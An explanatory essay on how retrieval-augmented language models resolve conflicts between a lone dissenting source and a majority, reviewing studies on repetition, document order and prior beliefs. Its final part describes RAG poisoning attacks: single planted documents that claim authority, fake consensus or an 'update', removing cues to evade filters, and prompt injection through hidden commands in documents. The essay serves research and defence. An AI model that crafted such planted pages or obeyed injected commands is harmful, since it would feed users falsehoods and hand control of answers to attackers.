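# Weighing a lone dissenting source against a consensus in AI reasoning

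## One source against many: the problem and its two errors

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches documents on a question and a language model then writes an answer from them. Developers use it because the knowledge a model gets from training has gaps and goes out of date. Bing Chat, Perplexity, ChatGPT search and Google's AI Overviews all work this way. The fetched documents often disagree, and a system that must give one answer then needs an aggregation rule, which is a procedure for getting from several conflicting claims to one. The rule may be unwritten and exist only in how a particular model responds.

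Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, set the process out in a single line. A user sends a query q. A retriever, which in a web product is a search engine, ranks the documents it holds by relevance and returns the top k passages, p₁ to pₖ. Software then joins an instruction i (something like "answer the query using the retrieved passages"), the query and the passages into one long text, and the model generates a response r:

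r = LLM(i ⊕ q ⊕ p₁ ⊕ … ⊕ pₖ)

The sign ⊕ means placing one text after another. The model can learn about the passages only from this combined text, its context. The context doesn't include who runs a website, how often its earlier pages turned out wrong, or whether its author copied from the site ranked above, unless somebody adds that information.

The passages often disagree, even on plain questions. In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) ran questions marked as unambiguous in an earlier dataset through Google Search and paid annotators to note which answer each of the top ten results supported. About 25% of the questions drew at least two different answers, 10% drew three or more and 3% drew four or more. For the release date of Kendrick Lamar's first album, Google's results in June 2024 supported July 2011, June 2003 and "end of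 the 2010s". The paper defines conflict loosely, counting any two differing answers. The splits were also usually less lopsided than one against nine, and a single answer had the support of at least half the results in only 29% of the conflicting cases. Following the majority looks safest in the extreme case, when only one source dissents.

### One page against nine

Suppose a brewery opened in either 1847 or 1874, and a search for the date returns ten pages. Nine give 1874. The tenth reads, "The date 1874 is a common error. The licence in the county archive shows that the brewery opened in 1847."

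In the first version of the story, the brewery opened in 1874, the archive holds no such licence, and an advertising agency wrote the tenth page to make the brand look older. In the second version, the brewery opened in 1847. A printer transposed two digits in a gazetteer a century ago, nine websites copied the wrong date from the gazetteer or from one another, and a local historian wrote the tenth page after checking the archive.

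The ten texts, the query and the instruction are identical in both versions, so a model that always picks the most likely next word will give the same answer in both. That answer is right in one version and wrong in the other. Neither a better prompt nor longer reasoning helps if the model has only those ten texts to work from.

Attackers have every reason to word planted pages like real corrections. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, describe one attack whose passages assert that "the latest data confirms" the false answer, another that adds timestamps and signs of authority, and a third that phrases the falsehood as an update. Planted pages in laboratory tests do often carry a giveaway, but it tends to come from how researchers built them. The released code of PoisonedRAG, a widely used attack, puts the target question at the start of every planted passage. When Kumar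 and Sahaym deleted that opening and changed nothing else, 93% of the passages still came up for their question, while the share that got past RAGuard, a published filter, rose from 19% to 76%. The filter had relied heavily on a cue that an attacker can remove with little effect on retrieval.

Both versions have counterparts outside the laboratory, where people plant pages with mixed success. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports that four search tools cited an invented concept within a week, but most other planted topics were not picked up. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, found that popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods from foreign states, though AI summaries above search results did worse.

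Most sources can be wrong even without an attacker. In *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2015) collected the figures that 55 stock-price websites and 38 flight-status websites published in July and December 2011, two fields in which they had expected clean data. Only 70% of the correct values appeared on more than half of the sources, and for over 10% of the correct values, a wrong value had at least as many sources. Some sites shared data with others, and the shared data was often of low quality, as in the gazetteer example. These figures are old and come from structured tables rather than prose. The correct stock values were also chosen by a vote, among five well-known financial sites, so the true share of wrong majorities could be somewhat different, though it is very unlikely to be zero.

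### Hijack and missed correction

The two versions of the brewery story correspond to two errors. In a hijack, a wrong minority, usually a planted one, determines the answer. In a missed correction, a mistaken majority overrules a minority that is right.

Suppose a system, given these ten pages, answers 1847 with probability p. It is then hijacked with probability p in the first version and misses the correction with probability 1 − p in the second. These probabilities always add up to one, so reducing one error increases the other by the same amount. An operator worried about planted pages can instruct the model to side with the majority, which lowers p and makes hijacks less likely but missed corrections more likely. A standing preference for dissenters does the reverse.

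The best setting of p depends on how often lone pages are right. Call that share s. Over many cases of this shape the error rate is

(1 − s)p + s(1 − p) = s + p(1 − 2s)

If lone pages are right less than half the time, the sum of the two error rates is lowest at p = 0, where the system always follows the majority. When s is 10%, that policy errs in 10% of cases and misses every correction. It still does the least harm overall unless a missed correction is more than nine times as harmful as a hijack. A missed correction about a brewery's age would not be that harmful, but one about a withdrawn drug might be, if nine pages still give the old dose.

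Nobody has a good figure for s. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had experts label the disagreements in real Google results for 458 queries, with about nine results each. They found 62 conflicts caused by outdated information and only 5 caused by misinformation. These counts are weak evidence that a dissenting page is more likely to be up to date than false, because the researchers picked queries prone to conflict, some of them from a dataset about fast-changing facts, and they warn that the proportions are not natural ones. They also attribute the scarcity of misinformation partly to search engines, which demote bad pages. No survey can settle s for good, because s also depends on the rule a system follows. Once a widely used system starts accepting lone corrections, people have more reason to write fake ones.

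Overall accuracy hides the trade-off because the majority is usually right. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees* avoids this by splitting its test problems into two groups.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) concerns votes among several AI agents rather than documents, but the same arithmetic applies. Majority voting scores 0% by construction on cases where the majority is wrong and a minority is right. The paper's own method, which compares the reasoning behind rival answers where they diverge, recovers some of those cases and still gets 97% right on one set of school mathematics problems where the majority was correct. So the trade-off constrains a fixed preference for either side, but it eases when there is something further to inspect, and a mathematical argument offers more to inspect than a date alone.

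Research on planted documents has measured hijacks far more carefully than missed corrections. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences, and 12 give no false-positive rate (the share of legitimate documents that a filter discards) at the setting the defence actually uses. When they rebuilt one type of filter, which looks for contradictions and keeps the largest set of documents that agree, it discarded 42% of the clean documents. Few of those can have been lone corrections, but a filter that keeps the largest agreeing set would discard a lone correction almost by definition. The imbalance is partly practical, because a researcher who plants a falsehood knows which page is wrong, whereas a test of missed corrections needs cases where most pages are wrong and somebody has established the truth independently. Human labels are an uncertain substitute for that independent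 check, because the annotators in Liu and colleagues' study gave majority support as their most frequent reason for believing an answer.

A system can also do well on one side of the problem and badly on the other. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, the strongest of them from 2025, separately on misinformation and on outdated claims. GPT-5 came first on both, with 61.5% on misinformation and 68.0% on outdated claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro was close behind on outdated claims, at 65.7%, but scored only 38.6% on misinformation. The questions came with two or three pieces of evidence on average, so they do not reproduce a nine-to-one split. The outdated claims also carried explicit dates, which may be missing or faked on a web page.

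### Three kinds of conflict

"Conflict" covers several situations in this literature, and a remedy for one can do harm in another. The usual classification comes from Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, and *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) still uses it. In an inter-context conflict, one document contradicts another. In a context-memory conflict, a document contradicts what the model absorbed in training, either because the world has changed since then or because the document is false. (Their remaining category, intra-memory conflict, concerns a model that answers differently when a user rephrases the question, and needs no documents.)

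A lone dissenting source conflicts with other documents, but the model's memory is always involved to some degree. The training data of a model trained on the web probably included the nine brewery pages, or pages like them, so the model may favour 1874 before the search begins. That preference is poor evidence for 1874, since it may come from the same gazetteer. Xiang and colleagues treat the model's prior knowledge as absent or unreliable, reasoning that retrieval would otherwise be unnecessary.

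Some conflicts are only apparent, because the question has more than one meaning. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the capital of Georgia, which is Tbilisi if the user means the country and Atlanta if they mean the US state. The paper defines a question as ambiguous if its valid answers cannot all be true under a single reading. "Where is the Colosseum?" is therefore unambiguous, because Rome, Italy and Europe are all correct under the same reading.

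Majority rules work especially badly when sources only appear to conflict. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) use the example of Michael Jordan's birth year, which is 1963 for the basketball player, 1956 for a professor of the same name, and 1998 in a document they falsified. A good answer includes 1963 and 1956, even if only one page mentions the professor, and leaves out 1998. Counting votes can't separate 1956 from 1998 when each appears on one page. Apparent conflicts are also common. In the stock and flight data, Li and colleagues traced nearly half of the inconsistencies to some kind of ambiguity, 30% to plain mistakes and 20% to out-of-date data. The brewery's two dates could both be right if it brewed its first beer in 1847 and moved to its present site in 1874. The running example assumes that somebody has already ruled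 this out and that exactly one of the dates is right.

### What could tell the two versions apart

The ten texts are identical in both versions, so only evidence from outside the texts can distinguish the versions. That evidence could include each source's record. The historian may have published forty pages that held up, and the agency's site may be three weeks old. It could also include where the pages got their information. If all nine go back to one gazetteer, they amount to a single observation, and the disagreement is closer to one source against one.

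Limits on what an attacker can control are a different sort of information, because they concern the whole set of pages. Xiang and colleagues mostly test one malicious passage among ten, the same ratio as in the brewery example, and argue that a search engine makes it unlikely that an attacker will control all the top results. They add that the problem is solvable only if useful honest passages outnumber malicious ones, and they do not rely on rank or timestamps, because an attacker can manipulate both. Such a limit protects against the advertising agency but does not help the historian, whose nine opponents are honest but wrong.

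The last candidate is to check the claim itself. The tenth page names a licence and an archive, so somebody can find out whether the archive holds the licence.

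## How language models settle conflicts among retrieved documents

An ordinary RAG system resolves conflicts among documents by whatever habit it learned in training. It never contacts the archive, and it has no separate step that counts the pages or compares their authors. Researchers identify this habit by changing one feature of the documents at a time, such as how many support each side, and recording how much the answer changes.

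Early experiments mostly set one text against another. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, describes ConflictingQA (Wan et al., 2024) as pairing one document for "yes" with one for "no". *WikiContradict* (2024) used contradictory passages from Wikipedia, and human raters found that all the models they judged struggled to reflect the contradiction in their answers. Xie et al. (2024) and Jin et al. (2024) reported that models tend to side with the majority.

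Later work has complicated that last finding, because a majority usually differs from a minority in several ways at once. It has more sources behind it, it puts the same answer in front of the model more often, and it probably agrees with what the model absorbed in training. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, separated the first two of these. Naphade measured the third. (RAMDocs, the dataset behind Wang and colleagues' Michael Jordan example, adds ambiguous questions and irrelevant documents to the mix.)

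### How GroupQA works

GroupQA, a dataset Naphade published in January 2026, contains 1,635 yes-or-no questions and 15,058 documents. GPT-4o wrote the questions on 95 topics. Two examples are "Does caffeine improve long-term memory?" and "Is nuclear power considered renewable?" Naphade used a template to turn each question into a statement and its denial, then collected the top ten Google results for each. Searching for both sides produces an almost even split, with an average of 4.54 documents for "yes" and 4.67 for "no". A user who searched only the question might get a less even split.

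Two language models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled the stance of every document as affirmative, negative or neutral, and Naphade dropped a question if they disagreed. The exact procedure is a little unclear because the paper's appendix lists only GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but a manual check of 100 labels confirmed 99 of them. Another model then picked the paragraph of each document closest in meaning to the question. The models under test saw only these paragraphs, without web addresses or dates. About three quarters of the documents were rated weak on a scale based on citations and expert testimony.

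Each experiment compares two probabilities:

P_prior = P(Yes | q)

P_posterior = P(Yes | q, D)

Here q is the question and D is the set of documents. The prior is the model's answer from memory alone, and the posterior is its answer after reading the documents. Naphade rescales both so that the probabilities of "yes" and "no" add up to one, and counts a flip when the model's answer changes from one to the other. Because the questions are controversial and have no answer key, the results show what shifts a model's answer but not whether the shift is towards the truth.

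| Model | Sides with majority | Answer changed by full set | Flips: distinct opposing documents | Flips: paraphrases of one opposing document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 73% | 17.1% | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 68% | 21.5% | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69% | 12.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 70% | 10.4% | 67.3% | 73.7% |

### The number of documents on each side

With all the documents in the context, the four models gave the majority answer on 68 to 73% of questions. These rates overstate the documents' influence, so they are a poor measure of how much a model defers to the majority. Llama-3.1-70B matched the majority on 69% of questions, but the documents changed its answer on only 12.1%, so it must have given the majority answer on at least roughly 57% without them. This is unsurprising, since the search results and the training data come from the same web.

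Naphade's other experiments better isolate the effect of the number of documents. Each test first establishes which answer the model favors, then adds up to ten documents that all oppose it. About two thirds of answers flipped. Those that flipped took an average of between 1.27 and 1.52 distinct documents, so one or two were usually enough. Models needed more when the context already held one document for each side.

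The first misleading document also had most of the effect in a quite different setting, where agents search many pages and then write a report. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested six such systems, and none reached the false conclusion without misleading documents. The average rate of false conclusions rose to 54.7% with one misleading document and 61.0% with three, but was 58.3% with five. If the systems had strictly counted sources, the fourth and fifth documents would have raised the rate further.

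Few experiments test a single dissenter. The closest one is in *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026), although it used records of other agents' choices, which are much shorter than web pages. A model read five records, four supporting one convention and one supporting another, and then chose between the two. Moving the lone dissenting record from the oldest position to the newest raised the probability of the minority choice by 0.677 in a model with 14 billion parameters, but by only 0.038 in one with 32 billion. With two records against one, the same move raised it by 0.903 in the smaller model and 0.276 in the larger.

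Moving the dissenting record did not change the ratio, so a rule that only counted records would have produced no difference. In the smaller model, the dissenter's position had a very large effect even at four to one. The larger model behaved more like a counter, and two extra majority records removed most of the effect of position. The experiment cannot show whether a ratio of nine to one would remove the effect entirely, or whether long documents would bring it back.

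### Repetition and wording

In the brewery example, nine pages give 1874. A model could be responding to the number of websites that give the date or to the number of times it reads "1874", and the two usually rise together. Schuster and colleagues found a way to separate them.

They gave 13 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) pairs of tables about invented people, buildings and organisations. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. Nothing in training could favour either version. With one table from a government agency and one from a social media account, the models generally preferred the agency. The researchers then strengthened the social media side in three ways, and measured how far the models' preference shifted from the one-against-one case:

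- Two different accounts each supplied the same table, so the answer appeared twice with two sources behind it. The preference shifted by 33.9 points on average.
- The same account supplied the table twice, so the answer appeared twice with one source behind it. The shift was 30.0 points.
- One table named both accounts in its heading, so the answer appeared once with two sources behind it. The shift was 6.2 points.

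The second account made little difference unless it added a second copy of the text. In both conditions with a second copy, all 13 models turned against the agency. The researchers showed every combination in every order, so position can't explain the result. The setting is artificial, and the models had to choose between options without reasoning first, but the comparison between the three conditions has unusually few confounds.

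Results on GroupQA, which uses real web text, are similar but less clear. Naphade compared several distinct documents that opposed the model's prior with several paraphrases of one such document. Paraphrases flipped more answers in all four models, including Llama-3.1-70B (69.8% against 62.9%) and the Gemini model (75.6% against 63.7%). On the 200 questions in this test, the Llama gap is about 14 answers. Part of the gap may arise because GroupQA averages fewer than five documents per side, so many questions lack ten distinct opposing documents, whereas a language model can write ten paraphrases of any document. Style may explain another part, since Schuster and colleagues cite earlier work in which models preferred text written by a language model.

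In the same data, distinct documents flipped more of Llama's answers than paraphrases did when only one or two documents opposed its prior. Paraphrases flipped more only as their number grew. Llama also discounted paraphrases more when the context had started with one document on each side, although the smaller models did not do so consistently. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) cites studies in which models recognised cues of a shared origin but did not use them.

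The user's wording can also shift the result. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) tested this on health questions with documents that supported harmful answers. After reading these documents, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model got 62.0% of neutrally worded questions right, but 84.4% when the wording favoured the correct answer. Two other models showed smaller gaps. Someone who asks "Why did the brewery open in 1847?" may therefore get a different date from someone who asks when it opened, even if the model retrieves the same ten pages for both.

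### The model's prior belief

How much should a model's own prior count once it has read the documents? Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, give a precise benchmark. They work with log-odds. The log-odds of an answer against a rival are the logarithm of its probability divided by the rival's probability, so zero means the two are equally likely. When a tool or a user proposes an answer, their model of the update is

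L_after = w · L_before + t

L_before and L_after are the log-odds of the proposed answer before and after the proposal, t is the amount the proposal adds, and w is the weight on the prior, L_before. Under Bayes' rule, w equals 1, so the prior carries over in full and the evidence adds to it. On arithmetic problems, Kawada and Kellis measured values of w between 0.20 and 0.65 in nine models.

A weight that low weakens the prior considerably. Suppose there are only two possible answers and a model gives the correct one a probability of 95%. With w = 0.4, that prior counts only as much as a 76% prior would at full weight, even before the model accounts for the wrong answer it was shown. These tests used proposed answers to sums rather than web documents, so the exact weights may not carry over.

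Language models often abandon facts they know when the context contradicts them. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a Qwen3 model on 995 questions it had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. Misleading context, such as a group of peers agreeing on a wrong answer, cut its accuracy from 100% to 33.8%. Facts held up better when the model also knew related facts. As the number of opposing peers grew, accuracy fell from 90% to 80% on these well-connected facts and from 76% to 60% on isolated ones. A version of the model that reasons before answering lost less accuracy on both. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports that six open-weight models switched to a specific wrong answer in 75.4% of the cases they had got right, after reading only a false text that supported it.

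Models also rely on prior knowledge when they should set it aside. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) describes a test in which models were instructed to answer strictly from the context, which contained statements such as "black coffee has milk". Every model except Gemini 3 Flash was less accurate than with contexts that matched the real world. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost about 16 percentage points. These results are consistent with each other if w lies between zero and one, because the prior then still interferes when the model should ignore it but doesn't protect enough against errors when it is right.

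Larger models seem to give up their priors less easily, though the size of this effect is uncertain. Naphade calls the average absolute change from prior to posterior "plasticity", and reports 0.075 for DeepSeek-R1-8B against 0.0074 for Llama-3.1-70B, a tenfold difference. But these numbers almost equal the change in each model's average probability of "yes", in which moves towards "yes" and towards "no" cancel out. A separate fit across ten models from the Llama and Qwen families gives a much gentler curve:

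plasticity = 0.180 · x^(−0.097)

where x is the model's size in billions of parameters. That works out at about 0.15 for an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.12 for one with 70 billion. Size explained a bit under half of the variation in this fit. Kawada and Kellis also found that models of the same size can differ in how they integrate evidence, so "bigger means more stubborn" is at best a loose rule.

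A model with a strong prior may reject a lone correction, even when the prior only repeats the gazetteer's misprint. A model with no prior can't tell true reports from false ones by their content alone. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), models accepted true and false reports about invented people at nearly the same rates.

### The order of the documents

Under Bayes' rule, independent pieces of evidence give the same result in any order. The order does affect language models' conclusions, but not always in the same direction.

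Models tend to favor the first document in a set. Naphade gave models one document for each side and swapped their order. Llama-3.1-70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its prior answer when the document supporting that answer came first. Yang and colleagues found a larger effect when they asked models for a balanced summary. They estimated each document's contribution by removing documents in different combinations and measuring how much less likely the model's summary became. For Llama-3.1-8B, the first document accounted for 69.0% of the total contribution when different people or things shared a name, though these sets averaged only about three documents. Its share was 35.0% on questions about contested opinions, where an equal split among four or five documents would give each just over a fifth.

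All seven models in Yang and colleagues' study favour the first document, and shuffling the documents doesn't help, since some document always comes first. They had more success changing the model's internal activity, shifting its activity on the full set of documents towards the average of its activity on each document alone. For Llama-3.1-8B, this raised accuracy on conflicts caused by outdated information from 19.5% to 38.7%. For the larger GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy rose only from 63.2% to 64.1%. The method needs access to a model's internals, so someone who rents a closed model can't use it.

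When evidence arrives as a sequence of messages, the last item can have the advantage instead. Kawada and Kellis's equation predicts this. After two messages with pushes t₁ and t₂, applying the rule twice gives

L_after = w² · L_before + w · t₁ + t₂

By the time the second message arrives, the first has become part of the prior, so it is discounted in the same way. If w is 0.4, it keeps only 40% of its influence. The paper reports order effects of the predicted kind, and the lone record in the convention experiment also gained from coming last. The difference from Naphade's result may come from the format, since a block of documents differs from a running history, but nobody has tested that explanation across the same set of models. Developers therefore can't assume that the top search result has the most influence, or that a model will ignore a correction at the bottom.

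### Noticing a conflict and explaining the answer

Models often detect a conflict without mentioning it. When Naphade asked them directly, they detected contradictions in about 90% of cases and correctly matched documents to sides in about 76%. Matching was less accurate in highly one-sided sets, which is where a lone dissenter would appear. Yang and colleagues could tell most conflicting inputs from consistent ones using only a model's internal activity.

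By default, models tend not to mention conflicts among retrieved documents. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), models searched a long text that contained two contradictory names. Even when the text was about 1,000 words long, nearly all answers gave only one of the names. This is understandable because the prompt asked for only a name, but the models still didn't mention a large majority of the contradictions after the researchers removed that instruction.

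A model's explanation of its choice is unreliable too. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document's removal would change its answer most, then removed each document in turn to check. The model named the right document on 26% of 200 questions. Guessing among nine documents would score about 11%, so the model had a little insight. The test is harsh when all the documents have a small effect, because tiny differences then decide which one counts as most influential. Even so, a user who asks why the model rejected the historian's page can't rely on the answer.

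### Rational use of evidence or mere counting?

Siding with the majority can be perfectly rational. Suppose every source is right with the same probability r, the sources err independently, and only two answers are possible. If n documents support an answer and m oppose it, Bayes' rule gives

L_after = L_before + (n − m) · log(r / (1 − r))

Under these assumptions, only the difference between the number of documents on each side matters. With r = 70%, nine pages against one multiply the odds in favour of 1874 by about 880. Naphade removed web addresses and dates, which left the models with little basis for treating one document as more reliable than another. A model that sided with the majority there roughly matched the formula, so Naphade's description of models as "heuristic followers" is a bit unfair on that point.

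Evidence suggests that models also respond to what documents contain. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined 746 medical exam questions that had drawn unanimous answers. Researchers retrieved evidence against each answer and had a small model, Qwen3-8B, reconsider. It abandoned 14.0% of the wrong answers but only 4.2% of the right ones. With irrelevant documents, it abandoned 1.0% of the wrong answers and 0.2% of the right ones, and an instruction to play devil's advocate, given without documents, changed none, so the content of the counter-evidence made the difference. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), models comparing two equally large groups of statements favoured the one with the higher share of positive statements in seven of eight settings, so they can use proportions as well as totals.

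The argument that models merely count documents rests on cases where counting and the formula give different results. A second copy from the same account adds nothing to n, because it is not a new source, yet it moved Schuster and colleagues' models almost as much as a real second source did. Changing the order of the documents adds no evidence either. In logic problems, Kawada and Kellis found that models adopted proposed answers at rates of 93 to 100% after correctly rejecting the same answers in a separate check, so their ability to evaluate the evidence had little influence on what they wrote.

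Naphade's test of step-by-step reasoning is weaker evidence than it seems, because the prompt asked for reasoning after the model had answered, which invites rationalisation. The prompt changed the models' average probabilities by less than half a percentage point, and Naphade concludes that the reasoning merely rationalised the answer. Xu and colleagues' result for a model that reasons first is more encouraging. The closed models in these studies, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also no longer the newest. They had not solved the problem. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 54.6% on misinformation, and no model reached 45% on conflicts that required following a chain of reasoning to find the flawed step.

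On balance, the models' default behaviour is better described as counting text, though position and prior belief can tilt the count. Counting gives sensible answers when documents are independent and equally good, which happens often enough to make it look like judgement. It offers little help to the historian, who has one page against nine that repeat a misprint. The advertising agency could improve its chances by publishing its page several times in different words. Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition. This weakened the effect of repetition, but in most cases not enough to restore the models' original preferences.

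## How one planted document can take over an answer

The brewery's advertising agency could publish its page several times, but one copy may be enough. Since 2025, researchers have built attacks that change a model's answer with a single document per question, and a few people have changed the answers of public chatbots with a page or two.

### Two conditions for a planted document

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out two conditions that a planted text must meet. The retriever has to rank the text among the top k for the question (the retrieval condition), and the text then has to lead the model to the false answer (the generation condition). They test the second condition by checking whether the model gives the false answer when the planted text is its only context. This is easier than the real task, since a text that produces the false answer on its own may not do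 so when the model is also given other passages.

PoisonedRAG shows that planted texts must both resemble the question and support the false answer to succeed reliably. The experiment planted five texts among 2.7 million genuine ones for each test question from Natural Questions, a standard factual question set. Texts that only resembled the question were retrieved nearly every time but produced the false answer in 3% of cases. Texts that only supported the false answer made up about half of the retrieved texts and succeeded in 69% of cases. Texts that did both succeeded in 97%.

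That last figure is little guide to the effect of a lone dissenter, because the system retrieved five texts and the attacker had planted five, so the false texts usually filled the whole context and left no genuine passage to contradict them. A less prominent test is closer to the brewery example. The attack succeeded in 48% of cases with one planted text among five, 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with five, so the first planted text had almost as much effect as the other four together. If every genuine text had given the right answer, a majority vote would have produced 0% for one or two planted texts and 100% for three or more.

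### Why a shared context sets no limit

In a vote among ten pages, whoever writes one page controls one vote. The answer 1874 still wins nine to one, however persuasive that page is.

No similar limit applies when a model reads all the pages together. The response depends on the combined text, with no separate term for each page, so changing the tenth page alone can turn the response into anything the model can write. A page can also make claims about the other pages, which a ballot can't do. The tenth brewery page calls 1874 "a common error". If the model treats this as true, the nine other pages become examples of the error and no longer count against 1847.

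Differential privacy, a mathematical standard for protecting personal records, shows what a limit would look like. Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, apply it to RAG. A randomised system M meets the standard if, for any two collections X and X′ that differ in one document and any set of outputs S,

P[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(X′) ∈ S] + δ

where ε and δ are small numbers that the designer fixes in advance. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, an answer that had a 5% probability without a given document could have at most about 8% with it. Ordinary RAG has no such ceiling. Arzanipour and colleagues want the limit in order to hide whether a private record is in the collection, and they describe a way of getting it by adding random noise to the retriever's relevance scores. As a protection against planted pages it would have an obvious cost, because the same 8% would apply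 to the historian's page.

### False statements and hidden instructions

Some planted pages give the model a command, such as an order to print a certain answer, instead of evidence. Attackers often place the command where human readers won't notice it. Researchers call this technique prompt injection, and Zou and colleagues distinguish it from planting false knowledge.

Rules for weighing evidence can protect a model only against false statements. The model can discount a statement, compare it with others or check it, but a command in a planted document is neither true nor false, and a model that obeys it is no longer weighing evidence. The remedy is to stop the model from treating retrieved text as instructions.

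The two attacks also respond differently to the same countermeasure. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Logic Hijacking of RAG*, paraphrased each retrieved passage before the model read it. On MS MARCO, a set of web search questions, this cut the success rate of embedded commands from 48% to 15%, but the rate for a false account of how the record had changed fell only from 40% to 39%. Paraphrasing can destroy the wording of a command, but it preserves a false claim if done well. On two other question sets, paraphrasing weakened the commands much less.

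### From five documents to one

Planting several texts per question is more work for an attacker and easier for a defender to spot, so Zhang, Chen and colleagues allowed the attacker only one in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025). Chang, Li and colleagues later introduced AuthChain in *One Shot Dominance* (2025). Its single document addresses every part of the question and claims the backing of an authority. Lu, Li and colleagues, in *ToxicRAG* (2026), and Zhao and colleagues independently designed documents that say the old answer was once correct and present the false one as an update. The three later papers all retrieved five documents per question, used the same three question sets, and also tested PoisonedRAG with one text instead of its usual five.

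| Work | Models | Success of its own attack | PoisonedRAG with one text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, two Llama 3 models, DeepSeek-V3 | 74–90% | 25–69% |
| Lu and colleagues | Four open-weight models, 4 to 8 billion parameters | 61–91% | 22–46% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Four open-weight models, 8 to 70 billion parameters | 24–82% | 10–47% |

These ranges don't show which attack is strongest, because success rates depend heavily on test conditions. AuthChain succeeded on 80% of Natural Questions against Llama-3.1-8B when Lu and colleagues ran it, but on only 58% when Zhao and colleagues did. Zhao and colleagues searched the full collection of 2.7 million passages. Lu and colleagues searched 115 to 127 genuine passages together with 100 planted ones, so nearly half of what the system retrieved was planted, though much of it was for other questions. They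 also had little more than one genuine passage per question, so a false document typically competed with one relevant genuine passage rather than nine.

Scoring methods also inflate some of the success rates. Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the false answer appeared anywhere in the response. They therefore counted a GPT-4 response that named John Williams as the composer of *The Phantom of the Opera* "in an alternate universe" and then named the real composer. When people checked the responses, GPT-4's rate fell from 97% to 92%. Chang and colleagues also used string matching. Zhao and colleagues had a model judge whether the response endorsed the false answer, and people who reviewed a sample of its verdicts agreed with 98% of them.

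Few tests cover current models. The newest model in these tests is Gemma 4 12B, a small open-weight model from 2026. Zhao and colleagues' attack succeeded against it on 58% of questions from Natural Questions, 74% from HotpotQA (which requires combining facts) and 24% from MS MARCO. A larger model was not reliably safer. Llama-3-70B gave the false answer on 74%, 81% and 50% of questions in the three sets, compared with 82%, 82% and 40% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Neither 2026 paper tested a leading commercial model, so we don't yet know how well those resist a single well-made document.

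### When the other documents are right

Success rates over a whole question set mix cases where honest passages contradict the planted one with cases where they contain nothing useful. In a cleaner test, Chang and colleagues chose 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer from memory and replaced the correct answer with a false one in some genuine documents. They then varied the share of documents that were still correct.

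When three quarters of the documents were correct, plain false documents misled GPT-4o on just 2.5% of questions. A lone falsehood tends to fail when the model already knows the answer and most of the context supports that answer. With a claim of authoritative backing added, the same falsehood succeeded on 46.1% of questions. A larger share of correct documents didn't reliably help. When that share rose from two thirds to three quarters, the success rate fell from 7.6% to 2.5% for plain falsehoods but rose from 43.5% to 46.1% for those with claimed backing.

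A companion experiment reversed the roles, so that most of the documents were false ones written by GPT-4. Even when three quarters of the documents were false, GPT-4o answered 79.7% of questions correctly, and 88.2% when the true document laid out its evidence in a connected chain. The model's memory may have helped, since the questions were about well-known facts. Still, the result is encouraging for the historian, whose page would benefit from a clear account of the licence and the archive. It also means that a system can't simply distrust well-argued documents, because the same qualities make both falsehoods and corrections persuasive.

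### A consensus inside one document

The planted documents in *ToxicRAG* claim that a group of authorities has come to agree on the false answer. The model receives one such text, and nothing else in its context shows whether these authorities exist or agree, so it may treat one author's claim as a consensus.

With independent sources that are each right 70% of the time, Bayes' rule gave odds of about 880 to 1 for 1874. Suppose the agency adds one sentence to the tenth page, claiming that fifteen archives have confirmed 1847. If a reader counts each archive as a separate source in place of the page itself, there are fifteen sources for 1847 against nine for 1874, and the odds favour 1847 by about 160 to 1.

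It is less clear whether language models add up claimed sources like this. Lu and colleagues varied the number of claimed authorities from 5 to 25 and found little change in success, but they did not test a version with none. In Schuster and colleagues' experiment with tables about invented people, naming a second account above a single table also had only a small effect. Together with the jump that Chang and colleagues found, these results suggest that claiming some backing has a large effect, while adding more claimed sources has little. The model seems to treat a report that evidence exists as if it were the evidence.

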